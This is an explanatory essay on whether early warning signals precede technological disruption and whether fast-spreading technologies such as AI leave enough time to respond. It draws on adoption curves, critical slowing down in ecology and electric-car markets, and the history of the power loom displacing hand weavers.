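# Early warning signals before technological disruption, and whether fast change removes them

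## What an advance signal is and how warning time is counted

Signs of trouble have often appeared years, sometimes decades, before a new technology put people out of work or damaged their health. Before the ozone hole became public knowledge in 1985, for example, scientists had predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals, would deplete the ozone that keeps much of the sun's ultraviolet light from reaching the ground. Measurements at one Antarctic site had also shown a decline in ozone. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, a global plan to phase out CFCs, in 1987, according to *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of such episodes by the research group AI Impacts.

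Many people now doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will allow useful advance warning. They argue that AI systems improve and spread so fast that by the time anyone recognises a warning, it will be too late to use it. Whether they are right depends on when a sign first becomes readable, how long the harm takes to follow, and how long people need to respond. Their argument tends to treat these three quantities as one.

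### Signals and disruptions

An advance signal is something people could observe before a disruption that gave them measurably more reason to expect it. A disruption is a large, hard-to-reverse loss of work, health, security or institutional function caused by the use of a technology.

"More likely" means that the chance of the disruption is higher given the observation than without it. This is true only if people would make the observation more often ahead of a disruption than when no disruption is coming. A magazine article predicting that a machine will wipe out an occupation does not meet this condition if magazines print such articles about nearly every machine.

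Cevolini (2016) argues in *The strongness of weak signals* that only someone who already knows the outcome can tell that a faint sign pointed to a large change. Discussions of missed signs therefore usually start from the disaster and work backwards. This is a fair objection to any history of warnings, since historians tend to choose cases in which something went wrong. It doesn't invalidate the concept of an advance signal, but anyone who claims to have found one has to show how useful the observation was to someone who did not know the outcome.

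Intelligence agencies try to avoid relying on hindsight by writing down, before any attack, the signs they would expect beforehand. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study of warning in the US intelligence services, reports that published criteria for a good indicator largely agree that it should be timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Uniqueness is probably the hardest of these to achieve with indicators from a technology, because rising sales of a machine are as consistent with a harmless commercial success as with coming layoffs.

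"Hard to reverse" is a weaker condition than some writers on AI use. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. One of their examples is society's dependence on electricity, since trying to do without it now would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale. If an occupation halves in five years and most of its members are too old to retrain, the loss still counts as hard to reverse, even if a government could in principle rebuild the trade at great expense.

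An advance signal is also different from a trigger event, which is what campaigners and historians call a shocking public incident that makes people act on a risk, whether or not it adds much information. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, made public in 1997, harmed nobody and had little to do with genetically modified crops, but AI Impacts lists it among the events behind Europe's growing opposition to them.

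### The warning-time inequality

Warning time is the time from the first recognisable advance signal to the disruption. Response time is the time people need to notice a signal, decide what to do and carry it out. A usable warning is one that satisfies a simple inequality:

warning time > time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out

Warning time starts when a signal becomes recognisable, which may be long before anybody in authority recognises it. If a report lies unread in a ministry for four years, those years use up part of the warning time and count as time to notice.

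As a hypothetical example, suppose a harm arrives twelve years after its first clear sign, and a government needs four years to notice the sign, three to decide what to do and four to carry out its decision. The response takes eleven years, leaving one to spare. If the same harm arrives after only six years, the sign is just as clear but useless unless the government can cut more than five years from its response.

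The idea comes from the study of military surprise. One principle Proctor draws from that literature is that a warning must leave officials time to make decisions and carry them out. He also describes a model of "decision space" from a US defence handbook, in which the room for preventing a threat shrinks as the threat becomes more likely and less ambiguous. Officials who wait for better evidence usually get it, but by then they have lost some of their earlier options. Acting at the first hint is also risky, because repeated false alarms dull the response to the next warning.

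The inequality leaves out partial responses and differences between responders. A response that is half finished when the harm arrives may still prevent a good part of it. Response times also differ. A software company might change a product within a week, while a legislature may take years to pass a statute and a typist in her fifties may never find comparable work, so a signal that gives the company enough time can be useless to the typist. In the ozone case, the Montreal Protocol came two years after the public discovery, but it was a plan for phasing chemicals out, and in 1987 most of that work remained to be done.

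### What each stage of a technology's spread reveals

How early a signal can appear depends on how a technology gets from the laboratory into ordinary work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide this process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal of legal book and article reviews, illustrates the three stages with law firms. A new large language model (a program that produces text) is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion is the tool's widespread adoption by law firms.

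Diffusion covers both the spread of a technology to more users and the growth in how much each of them uses it. For warning purposes, it helps to separate adoption, in which people start using the technology, from the reorganisation of work, in which employers change jobs and procedures around it. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank compare the changes in organisations and business models that diffusion requires to the electrification of factories. The slides also list ways to measure progress: benchmarks (standard tests of what a system can do), uplift studies (experiments on how much a tool improves people's performance), surveys and economic indicators. The table follows the law firm example through the four stages.

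| Stage | Example | Signal | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A laboratory builds a better language model | A demonstration or a test score | Whether anyone can make a useful product from it |
| Product | A company sells a legal research tool | The price, and trials of how much time the tool saves | Whether firms will buy it |
| Adoption | Lawyers use the tool every day | Uptake, from sales and surveys | Whether the tool adds to lawyers' work or replaces some of it |
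| Reorganisation of work | Firms hire fewer junior lawyers | First harms, in vacancies and wages | How far the loss will go |

Signals further down the table provide better evidence but leave less time. A demonstration comes earliest and is the weakest evidence, because many impressive demonstrations never turn into anything people buy. Price deserves more attention than it usually gets. Once a machine costs less than the labour it could replace, employers have a reason to switch, and an observer can see this before many of them have done so. First harms are the strongest evidence, but by the time they appear, what the warning was supposed to prevent has already begun.

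An observer can ignore the demonstrations, wait for solid uptake figures and still have time to act if decades separate the stages. But if a company sells a product on the day it announces the invention, and millions of people use it by the end of the year, the demonstration, the price and the uptake figures all arrive at about the same time. Narayanan expects limits on speed at every stage, partly because AI developers now have to learn from real-world use, as the makers of self-driving cars did over decades. How much the gaps between stages have narrowed has to be measured, and may differ between uses of AI.

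### Weak signals and the dilemma of control

The business strategist H. Igor Ansoff pointed out in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975) that most of the firms caught out by the oil crisis of the 1970s had modern forecasting and planning systems. Observers had blamed earlier corporate surprises on the lack of such systems. Ansoff thought that managers perceived threats too late and that the corporate planning cycle was too long for fast-moving events. In the terms of the inequality, firms were slow to notice and slow to decide. He proposed that they match their response to the quality of the information they had instead of waiting for better information. *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*, by Mankelwicz and Kitahara, sets out the scale he used. A manager may begin with only a sense of threat or opportunity, then learn its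 source, then roughly what its effects will be and when, then what responses exist, and finally how things will turn out. A weak signal gives the manager only the sense of threat and perhaps its source, which is too little for a full plan but enough to start looking for more information. Mankelwicz and Kitahara read Ansoff as saying that managers often see weak signals but search too little and too late.

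Holopainen and Toivonen argue in *Weak signals* that the concept originally lacked an accurate definition. Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, propose measuring weakness by the distance between a piece of information and what the person who receives it already knows. An engineer may therefore recognise a signal years before a labour minister could understand it, so the date on which a warning became available depends on who receives it.

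David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people know little early on because a young technology is still changing shape, and its effects become evident only as people build it into products, use it on a large scale and organise their affairs around it. The signal therefore gets stronger over the same years in which a response comes to take longer, so waiting for a clearer signal leaves less time for a slower response. Collingridge did not think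 this hopeless. His proposals, as Genus and Stirling list them, include keeping several technical options open, making performance less sensitive to error and managing entrenchment, and a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large ones. Nearly all of these measures shorten the response, and few depend on seeing further ahead.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions in Collingridge's picture, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and argues that changes in how science and innovation work have put them in doubt. The assumption about time is the most relevant to warning. If a technology passes from laboratory to general use within months, there may be almost no early stage when anyone could easily control it.

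### Two meanings of "fast adaptation removes the signals"

People who make this claim do not always mean the same thing by it. Some use "adaptation" loosely to mean adoption. They mean that users take up the technology so quickly that the signals, though visible, leave too little time to respond. We can settle this version of the claim, at least for past technologies, by comparing the time between the first recognisable signal and the harm with the time that a response needed.

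Others mean that the evidence goes missing. Adaptation, in the strict sense, is any change by people, firms or governments that reduces the harm from a given use of a technology, and it can be fast or slow whatever the pace of adoption. Suppose the law firms with the new research tool lay nobody off but stop replacing junior lawyers who leave. Layoffs stay at zero whether the graduates who would have applied find comparable work elsewhere or end up in worse jobs. In the first case, adaptation has offset most of the harm, and there was little to warn about. In the second, the harm is real but the layoff figures don't show it.

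Cevolini observes that people who act on a forecast change the circumstances under which it would have come true. After a successful warning, it is therefore also hard to show that the danger ever existed.

The claims are worth separating because rapid adjustment by society affects them in opposite ways. It shortens response time, which helps if the worry is a shortage of time. If the worry is a shortage of evidence, rapid adjustment may be the cause. The remedies also differ. Faster institutions are of little use against a harm that does not show up in any statistics. If a response takes ten years and only three are left, better statistics will not make it arrive in time.

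### Five conditions behind the historical comparison

Hoping that AI will allow usable warning because earlier technologies did means assuming that five conditions hold. Each can fail on its own, and AI might well meet one of them in office work but fail it in computer security.

1. Spread is slow compared with observation. Somebody has to collect figures, publish them and work out what they mean. If a technology reaches most of its users between one survey and the next, the survey records a change that has already happened.

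2. Signals are public. Anyone can read a price list or a newspaper advertisement. When the telling observation is a test result inside a company, outsiders must add the wait for disclosure to their time to notice.

3. Smaller effects of the same kind come before larger ones. A minor accident at a plant is informative about a major accident there because the two share causes. Some harms may have no small version, and a run of small harms of one type can be a poor guide to a large harm of another.

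4. A response can be finished in the time left. This is the inequality again, and it can fail even when everybody has seen the signal and agrees on what it means, for instance because building the defence takes longer than the harm takes to arrive.

5. Early damage is limited or reversible, and those affected have somewhere to go. Learning from the first harms is tolerable only if society can absorb them. For workers who lose their jobs, that means other employers who want what they can do, or can learn to do, and who are not taking up the same technology at the same time.

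## How the speed of change shortens warning

When a technology spreads faster, less time passes between the early signs of a harm and the harm itself. The signs stay as clear as before if the harm grows with the technology's use, but faster change can weaken them if the harm comes as a sudden shift.

### Gradual spread

The standard curve for gradual spread owes much to a study of hybrid corn, which is grown from seed bred by crossing inbred lines. Farmers in different parts of the United States adopted it at very different dates and speeds. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to its use in each state and crop reporting district. This let him describe the differences among areas with three numbers: when the spread began, how fast it went and where it levelled off. He traced the late starts to the time breeders took to develop hybrids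 suited to an area and the time seed producers took to enter it. A merchant of ordinary seed in a late area could therefore get warning by watching the earlier ones, but there are no earlier areas to watch when a technology becomes available everywhere on the same day.

In a later article for *Science*, Griliches (1960) pointed out how alike the curves were. Almost everywhere growth was slow at first, fastest near the midpoint and slow again towards the end. The use of combines, corn pickers and balers had grown in the same way.

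If everyone who could use a technology eventually does, the logistic curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

where p is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, t0 is the date when half of them have, and k sets the speed. Dividing the share that has adopted by the share that has not gives p/(1 − p) = e^(k(t − t0)). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides leaves

ln[p/(1 − p)] = k(t − t0)

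The left-hand side is known as the logit of p. It rises by the same amount, k, every year, so the time between any two shares a and b is

[logit(b) − logit(a)] / k

Takeover time is how long a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its possible users. The logit of 90% is 2.197 and the logit of 10% is −2.197, so takeover time is 4.39/k.

Suppose the first recognisable signal comes at 2% adoption and the disruption at 20%. The logits of these shares, −3.89 and −1.39, are 2.51 apart, and dividing that by 4.39 gives 0.57. The speed k cancels out, so warning time is 57% of takeover time at any speed. Suppose also that adoption figures appear a year late and that a government needs six years to decide on a response and carry it out.

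| | Takeover in 30 years | Takeover in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time, from 2% to 20% adoption | 17.1 years | 2.85 years |
| Delay before the figures appear | 1 year | 1 year |
| Time to decide and act | 6 years | 6 years |
| Time to spare | +10.1 years | −4.15 years |
| Adoption when the response is complete | 5% | 91% |

The signal still appears in both columns, but in the fast case nine in ten potential users have already adopted the technology by the time the response is ready. Under these assumptions, the warning comes too late to use if the takeover time is below about 12.3 years (7 ÷ 0.57).

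Looking for the signal earlier is of limited help. To get seven years' notice of a disruption when takeover lasts five years, an observer would have to recognise the signal when about one possible user in 1,900 had adopted the technology. A random survey of a thousand people would more likely than not find no users. Faster change also leaves fewer readings to work with. A yearly survey yields about 17 readings between 2% and 20% adoption in the slow case but only two or three in the fast one. When the readings are as noisy as those of labour surveys, two or three may not establish a trend.

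Sales figures give a rough estimate of takeover time while a technology is still rare, because logistic growth is then almost exponential. The doubling time is 0.69/k, so takeover time is about 6.3 times the doubling time. Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles*, found doubling times for electric cars of 1.3 years in the European Union, 1.0 in China and 1.7 in the United States. If those rates held, total car sales stayed level and electric cars eventually took the whole market, takeover would last about eight years in the EU, six in China and eleven in the US. All of these are too short for the seven-year response in the example. These are large assumptions, though, and the curve itself gives some reasons to doubt them.

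### Where the curve misleads

The adoption curve shows how many users a technology has, but harm often depends on how much they use it. Suppose the share of law firms with a drafting tool rises from 2% to 10%, and each firm comes to use it for five times as many documents. The number of machine-drafted documents grows twenty-five-fold, and an observer waiting for 20% adoption would miss this. Adoption figures can also overstate use, as when firms buy licences but hardly open the software.

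Nobody knows the ceiling in advance either. The yearly growth rate on a logistic curve is k times (1 − p/ceiling), where p is current adoption. At 2% adoption, a technology that will eventually reach everyone is growing at 98% of k, while one that will stall at 15% is growing at 87% of k. Few early surveys could detect a difference that small. Yet in the example above, the disruption happens at 20% adoption, which only the first technology reaches. Early adoption figures are therefore better evidence about when a disruption would come than about whether it will.

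Several technologies arriving together can shorten warning time even if none of them spreads unusually fast. Suppose three technologies each take over a different task in the same occupation, and all start at 2% adoption at the same time. If disruption comes when their shares add up to 20%, each needs to reach only 6.7%. That takes 0.285 of the takeover time, compared with 0.57 for a single technology to reach 20%. With a takeover time of thirty years, this leaves 8.6 years of warning, about a year and a half more than the seven-year response needs. An analyst who studies each technology separately would expect 17 years.

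Looking back on his corn study, Griliches described time in the logistic curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption advances with the calendar and the growth rate, k, does not respond to price or quality. In practice, it often does. Mercure and colleagues describe a loop in which rising sales reduce a technology's production costs and lower costs increase sales. They report that battery costs have fallen by more than 85% since 2010. If k rises partway through, an estimate from the early years will overstate the time left, and the observer will discover the error late.

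These faults affect the estimated length of the warning time, but not its basic relationship to speed. When harm depends on adoption, a technology that spreads six times as fast leaves a sixth of the warning time.

### Abrupt shifts and critical slowing down

A fish population may hold up for years under increasingly heavy fishing and then collapse within a few seasons. Ecologists and climate scientists picture a system that can collapse this way as a ball in a valley. Small shocks push the ball up the side, and it rolls back. As conditions worsen, the valley becomes shallower, until an ordinary shock can push the ball over the edge into a different valley, from which it may be hard to return.

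In a shallower valley the ball also rolls back more slowly. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and they look for it because it can show up while the ball is still near the bottom. The simplest equation for it is

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here x is the distance from the bottom, λ is the rate of recovery, and σ dW stands for random shocks of typical size σ. The average of x² grows by σ² per unit of time because of the shocks and shrinks by 2λ times its own size because of the recovery. The two balance when

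variance = σ² / (2λ)

Autocorrelation measures how closely each reading resembles an earlier one. For readings a time Δt apart, it is e^(−λΔt), where λ is the rate at which the system recovers from small disturbances. Variance and autocorrelation both rise as λ falls, so an observer who doesn't know where the tipping point is can look for fluctuations that get larger and last longer.

For example, with σ = 1, λ = 2 and time measured in months, the variance is 0.25, and readings about a week apart (Δt = 0.25) have an autocorrelation of 0.61. If λ falls to 0.2, the variance settles at 2.5, ten times higher, and the autocorrelation at 0.95.

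The word "settles" matters here. After a sudden fall in λ, the variance moves from its old value V0 towards its new one V1 according to

V(t) = V1 + (V0 − V1)e^(−2λt)

and the λ in the exponent is the new, small one. The more a system has slowed down, the longer the evidence takes to build up.

Suppose λ falls evenly from 2 to 0.2 over twenty years, and an observer calculates the variance over a moving two-year window. In the last window the variance averages about 1.7, almost seven times its original value. Now suppose the same fall happens overnight and the ball leaves the valley a month later. By then the true variance has reached 0.99, but 23 of the window's 24 months still reflect the old conditions, so the average has risen only from 0.25 to 0.27, or about 7%. Chance alone typically moves such an estimate by about 20%. A one-month window would exclude the old conditions but would contain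 only about four weekly readings, far too few to estimate a variance reliably.

Early warning indicators depend on conditions changing slowly compared with how quickly the system recovers from disturbances. A fast, abrupt shift can therefore remove the warning signals, but faster spread along a logistic curve does not.

Fast change can also postpone the visible shift. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* describes rate-delayed tipping, in which the system shifts only after conditions have moved some distance past the critical point.

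The delay grows with the rate of change, and according to the same 2021 paper, noise makes the timing highly variable. The old state is already unstable during this delay, so the delay provides little useful warning unless someone can quickly reverse the conditions.

In *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, Clements and Ozgul (2016) used simulated animal populations to test how much the speed of change affects early warning signals. In one model the population collapses abruptly at a threshold, and in the other it gradually declines to zero as harvesting exceeds growth. They increased the harvest at eleven rates, including zero, and ran each rate 100 times, for 1,100 populations per model. For each population they calculated five indicators, including autocorrelation and standard deviation, up to ten time steps before the collapse. They measured each indicator's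 trend with Kendall's tau, which is +1 for a steady rise, −1 for a steady fall and near zero for no trend.

The effect of harvesting speed on the warning signals depended on how much of the record was analysed. Faster harvesting produced stronger signals when every population had the same number of readings, roughly the last 240 before the collapse, because the population had moved further from its healthy state over that period. With the whole record, slower harvesting produced stronger signals, because a slow collapse leaves more readings to analyse. The exception was the standard deviation in the model without an abrupt threshold, where speed made little difference.

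Clements and Ozgul think the equal-length comparison fits existing conservation data, because the amount of data depends on when monitoring began. The whole-record comparison fits monitoring that will continue. A new technology seems closer to the second case, because nobody can have records of its effects from before it existed. A high score is also little guide to warning time, because Clements and Ozgul measured the trend over a record that stopped ten steps before the collapse. An observer living through those events would have had to recognise the trend much sooner. When records were short, even populations under no growing pressure had widely scattered scores, so some appeared to be heading for collapse.

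### When speed itself causes the shift

Some systems can withstand any fixed level of pressure but not a fast enough change in it. In one climate model, for example, peat soil has a stable state at every fixed temperature but releases a burst of carbon if the air warms faster than a critical rate. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, compare this to a ball in a valley that keeps its shape but moves sideways. The ball keeps up if the valley moves slowly, but if the valley moves too fast, the ball falls behind, rides up the side and goes over the edge.

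Their equation, with s for the position of the valley, is

dx/dt = (x + s)² − 1

For any fixed s, the ball rests at x = −s − 1, and the edge is two units away at x = −s + 1. Ritchie and Sieber let s rise from 0 to 3 along a logistic curve, so the takeover arithmetic applies here too. The ball keeps up as long as their speed parameter is below 4/3. At that critical speed, the valley takes about 1.1 time units to move through the middle 80% of its path. The ball's recovery time at the bottom, 1/λ, is half a time unit. In this model, the danger begins when most of the change in conditions happens within roughly twice the system's recovery time.

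The valley never becomes shallower, so earlier researchers had seen no reason to expect the usual indicators, according to Ritchie and Sieber's follow-up paper, *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016). The pair tested this by setting the speed parameter at 1.25, just below critical, and adding a little noise. The ball escaped the valley in about 36% of runs, whereas without noise it would always have stayed.

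Both indicators rose late. Autocorrelation had only just begun to increase when the valley was moving fastest, and variance rose noticeably only afterwards. They still gave some warning, but only because escapes were late too, peaking about 1.5 time units after the moment of fastest movement. It is fairly clear from the equation that the indicators rise because a ball that lags behind the valley recovers more slowly, even though the valley keeps its shape. The recovery rate is 2 at the bottom of the valley, 1 a quarter of the way to the edge and zero halfway there.

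One and a half time units is only three recovery times, or half a year for a market that takes two months to recover from a shock. Even this overstates the warning an observer would get, because Ritchie and Sieber calculated the indicators from the equation for the whole probability distribution, which is equivalent to watching an unlimited number of runs at once. Someone watching a single industry has only one run and must average over time, so the problem of the two-year window applies again.

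Researchers are still looking for better warning signals than variance and autocorrelation. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) compares newer indicators with these two, both in simulations where a system's stable state weakens and in simulations where it shifts.

### Electric cars and the question of whether markets tip

All this applies to technology only if technological disruptions are shifts of this kind, and many probably aren't. The logistic curve is the solution of dp/dt = kp(1 − p), in which any share p above zero grows. Zero is therefore not a stable state that the new technology has to escape, so there is no reason for fluctuations to slow down before it spreads. Growth is fastest at a 50% share, but that is not a tipping point.

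To get a tipping point one has to add a critical mass, a share c below which the technology dies out and above which it takes over:

dp/dt = kp(1 − p)(p − c)

Near zero, the recovery rate is now kc. If falling prices lower the critical mass, c, from 10% to 1%, the old market takes ten times as long to recover from each shock, and an observer might notice the slower recovery. Electric cars plausibly have such a threshold, because demand for them depends on chargers, and investment in chargers depends on the number of drivers. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* lists other self-reinforcing influences in Britain, such as changing social norms and sales mandates, as well as lobbying and misinformation that hold the change back. Software that an office can buy and use even if no one else does has no obvious critical mass.

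Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, looked for critical slowing down in Britain's market for second-hand electric cars. They call the signals "opportunity" signals rather than "warning" signals because they would welcome this shift, but the mathematics is the same. They used daily views of advertisements on Auto Trader, the country's largest car-selling website, from the start of 2018 to July 2023. They treated the dominance of petrol and diesel cars in those views as the stable state, or valley.

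Interest in electric cars jumped on five occasions in that period. Two jumps followed government announcements of a ban on new petrol cars, one followed a fuel shortage and two followed rises in fuel prices. Boulton and colleagues measured how long each jump took to fall 75% of the way back. This return time grew more than sixfold between November 2020 and June 2022. After removing the long-term trend from the data, they also found rising autocorrelation (tau 0.76, p = 0.016) and rising variance (tau 0.89, p < 0.001). For cars priced between £10,000 and £20,000, views seemed to shift abruptly from December 2022, and both indicators rose beforehand. But when they split the market into price bands, most of the trends were not statistically significant, particularly those in autocorrelation.

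The return times look impressive, but there are only five, and the shocks differed in kind. A government announcement is news for a few days, while high fuel prices can last for months, so interest may have faded more slowly after the later jumps simply because their cause lasted longer. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring relative change after each event controls for such differences, which seems right for the size of a shock but not for its duration.

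The referees' reports, which the journal published, raise other doubts. Lennart Baumgärtner asked what a tipping point could mean for a technology on an S-curve. He noted that with a two-year moving window, a single jump affects every window that contains it. He also questioned the significance test, which compared the data with 10,000 random reshufflings of the same readings. Boulton and colleagues replied that they had tried several window lengths and that the reshuffling was meant to destroy the data's memory. Baumgärtner's argument about the test is stronger, because the relevant comparison is a market whose memory stays constant, and a reshuffled series has no memory.

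The other referee, Gianluca Grimalda, thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to predict a switch to electric cars from a few episodes of slowing down. Boulton and colleagues agreed that a tipping point was not yet firmly established and softened their wording.

Mercure and colleagues, including all three researchers from the Auto Trader study, ran a similar test on car sales. They looked at the market share of petrol and diesel cars up to the start of 2020, when it began to drop sharply in Europe and China. Autocorrelation and variance had risen beforehand in China and in the combined figures for Germany, Britain and France. In the United States, where no sharp drop followed, they found no consistent signal. This is better evidence than the advertisement data because it includes a market that did not shift. However, it compares only three markets, and the researchers already knew when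 the drop had come when they chose where to cut off the data.

The University of Exeter's *'Tipping point' to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China*, a press release about this work, announces an "irreversible shift". The paper itself concludes only that the tipping point has occurred or lies within the next few years. Broker News later reported a dealer's statement, based on trade-body data, that Britain's used electric-car market grew by 32% in the first quarter of 2026, after growing by 45% in the previous twelve months. These figures don't settle whether a tipping point has been passed, because a logistic curve with no threshold could produce similar growth.

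The old technology may have a threshold even where the new one doesn't. Mercure and colleagues expect the decline of combustion cars to reinforce itself once they make up less than half of sales, as filling stations and repair shops close and manufacturers shut down production lines. People who depend on the old technology could then lose it abruptly even if the new one took over gradually. Adoption figures for the new technology would give them some warning if they knew roughly where the threshold was.

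Markets can also move faster than any physical system, because people act on what they expect. Grimalda gave the example of every government banning fossil fuels from tomorrow, which would tip the system overnight. Boulton and colleagues accept that such very fast forcing could eliminate the early warning signals. They think the car market was different, because governments had tightened emission rules over years and set bans for different dates.

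In the used electric car market, sales and lease data may have given better warning than the fluctuations did. Boulton and colleagues report that supply rose from March 2023, as cars sold on three-year leases during a jump in new sales in 2020 came up for resale. Prices fell, and some used electric cars became as cheap as comparable petrol models. Anyone who knew the 2020 sales figures and the usual length of a lease could have predicted the increase in supply more than two years ahead.

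## Technologies that replaced workers: looms, telephone exchanges and electric motors

The power loom, the automatic telephone exchange and the electric factory motor all spread slowly, and decades passed between the first sign of each and its main effects on work. How much people benefited from that time depended on when the sign became clear enough to understand, who understood it, how large the loss was and what anyone did before the loss came.

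### The power loom

Factories began spinning cotton by machine in the 1770s, and cheap yarn soon became plentiful. Weavers still worked by hand on looms at home, and manufacturers supplied their yarn and paid them by the piece. In 1784 Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, suggested to some men from Manchester over dinner that a machine could weave too. By his own later account, they told him it was impracticable. He knew nothing about machinery, but he built a mechanical loom and patented it in 1785.

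The patent is the earliest possible date for the first signal, but it is probably too early, because an observer in 1795 could reasonably have concluded that power weaving had failed. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) recounts the early attempts. The first machine needed two men to work it. Cartwright patented better designs and opened a mill with twenty looms, using a bull for power until he bought a steam engine. Other investors built a mill for 400 looms in 1790, but a fire destroyed it. Cartwright had spent about £30,000 without ever making a profitable loom.

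The better date is 1803, when William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first power loom to succeed commercially. Averaged over the working day, its shuttle crossed the cloth 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. The loom barely covered its costs, and only because factories ran it for twelve to fourteen hours a day and paid the women who operated it less than hand weavers earned. A machine for stiffening the yarn in advance, also patented in 1803, helped by letting one weaver and an assistant run two looms. A loom that can compete at about half a hand weaver's speed is a serious warning, because engineers can make it faster. Power looms matched a good hand weaver's speed by about 1820, and reached 100 crossings a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860.

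Allen argues that the power loom came into use because weavers were well paid. For about twenty years from the late 1790s, they earned more than building labourers because the spinning mills needed so many of them. The higher their wages, the slower a power loom could be and still pay for itself, so inventors had to improve it less before they could sell it. If this is right, the high earnings that made weaving look like a safe trade were a reason to expect machines to replace weavers, though probably few weavers saw them that way.

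Edward Baines, a historian of the cotton trade writing in 1835, put the number of power looms in Britain at 2,400 in 1813, 14,150 in 1820, 55,500 in 1829 and 100,000 in 1833. The statistician George Henry Wood later estimated that there were about 240,000 hand-loom cotton weavers in 1820 and 1830, 123,000 in 1840 and 43,000 in 1850.

These figures allow a rough test of the takeover arithmetic. Between 1813 and 1820, the number of power looms doubled every 2.7 years, which implies a takeover time of about 17 years. In 1820 there was one power loom for every seventeen hand weavers. An observer who extended the curve from there would have expected power looms to outnumber hand weavers by about 1831. They did so in the second half of the 1830s, so the forecast would have been decent, though several years early. Some of the evidence for it was in print by 1823. A text from that year, reproduced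 in Modern History Sourcebook, cites counts of steam looms around Manchester and treats their growing number as certain proof that they were better than hand looms. It also says that manufacturers who employed hand weavers admired the machine's cloth as soon as they saw it, because it was more even than anything their own weavers could make.

Weavers had a more immediate sign in the price of their work, but it was harder to interpret. Spartacus Educational's *The Decline in Handloom Weavers (Classroom Activity)* gives the average payment for weaving a 28-yard piece as 3 shillings in 1815, 2 shillings in 1820 and 1 shilling and 4 pence in 1830. Cottontown, a local history site, puts weekly pay at £2 (40 shillings) in 1805 and reports that few hand weavers earned as much as 7 shillings by the 1820s. The £2 figure looks high beside Spartacus Educational's average of 21 shillings for 1802, but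 pay clearly fell.

The power loom cannot explain the start of this fall in pay. *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the period, describes a strike of 10,000 weavers in 1813, when wages were already miserable and the machine was still "in its infancy". The strike failed, the authorities jailed strikers, and the government gave up trying to regulate wages. *The Industrial Revolution* also describes a cloth-making district that had few power looms but a third more weavers than the trade needed. Falling pay was therefore a poor indicator of the machine by Proctor's test of uniqueness, because overcrowding also lowers pay. By the mid-1820s overcrowding and machinery were both lowering pay, and a weaver could not tell how much of the fall was temporary.

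If the disruption began when earnings collapsed in the 1820s, Horrocks's loom gave about twenty years of warning and Cartwright's patent about forty. Both periods are long compared with the time most government responses take.

### Why people kept taking up hand weaving

Wood estimates that the number of hand weavers did not fall between 1820 and 1830, while the price of weaving a piece fell by a third. In 1840, an investigator named Hickson, quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, was surprised at how many hand looms were still at work in cotton despite "the gigantic competition of the power-loom".

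Part of the explanation is that weaving kept its good reputation after wages fell. Radcliffe, in *On Power Looms* (1828), remembered it as the "never-failing resource" his father had turned to after the family lost its land. A careful young man could save enough from a few years of weaving to set up as a manufacturer. Parents who had seen this happen had some reason to treat a few bad years as a temporary slump.

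The trade was also easy to enter. Radcliffe learned to card and spin cotton as a small child and moved to a loom when he was strong enough. A family that owned a loom could train a son without needing an employer to have a vacancy. Hiring never simply stopped, because more people could join the trade with each being paid less. For some newcomers, even the lower pay was presumably better than what they had left. *The Industrial Revolution* reports severe competition from Irish immigrants in the cotton district of western Scotland, where wages were "exceedingly low".

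Payment by the piece made matters worse. When the price falls, a household with no other income has to weave more pieces to buy the same food, and the extra cloth can push the price down again. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* describes Lancashire families working sixteen hours a day for next to nothing.

Hand weavers also kept enough work to stay hopeful. Early power looms wove coarse cloth and reached finer fabrics only gradually. According to Cottontown, manufacturers who installed power looms still gave hand weavers work but laid them off first when times were bad. Hand weavers were therefore a reserve that cost these manufacturers nothing in a slump. Orders returned with each recovery, which a young weaver could take as evidence that the trade had survived.

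If, as Allen argues, high wages made the power loom worth developing, then weavers who accepted lower pay made it less urgent to buy. This slowed the loom's adoption, which prolonged hand weaving and gave more young people time to take it up.

Much of the relief helped people survive as weavers but did little to help them move into other work. Parishes were already topping up many weavers' wages in the late 1810s and early 1820s, which the Open University counts as good times. Wealthy Scots contributed to large relief funds in 1819 and 1826, partly because the Scottish poor law provided less than the English one. In April 1826, more people were out of work in the Lancashire cotton district than at any time in memory, according to the *Manchester Guardian*, and weavers in east Lancashire revolted. The overcrowded cloth district described in *The Industrial Revolution* did somewhat better.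 The authorities there offered road work and plots of land as well as charity, many people moved permanently to outdoor work, and the number of weavers slowly fell.

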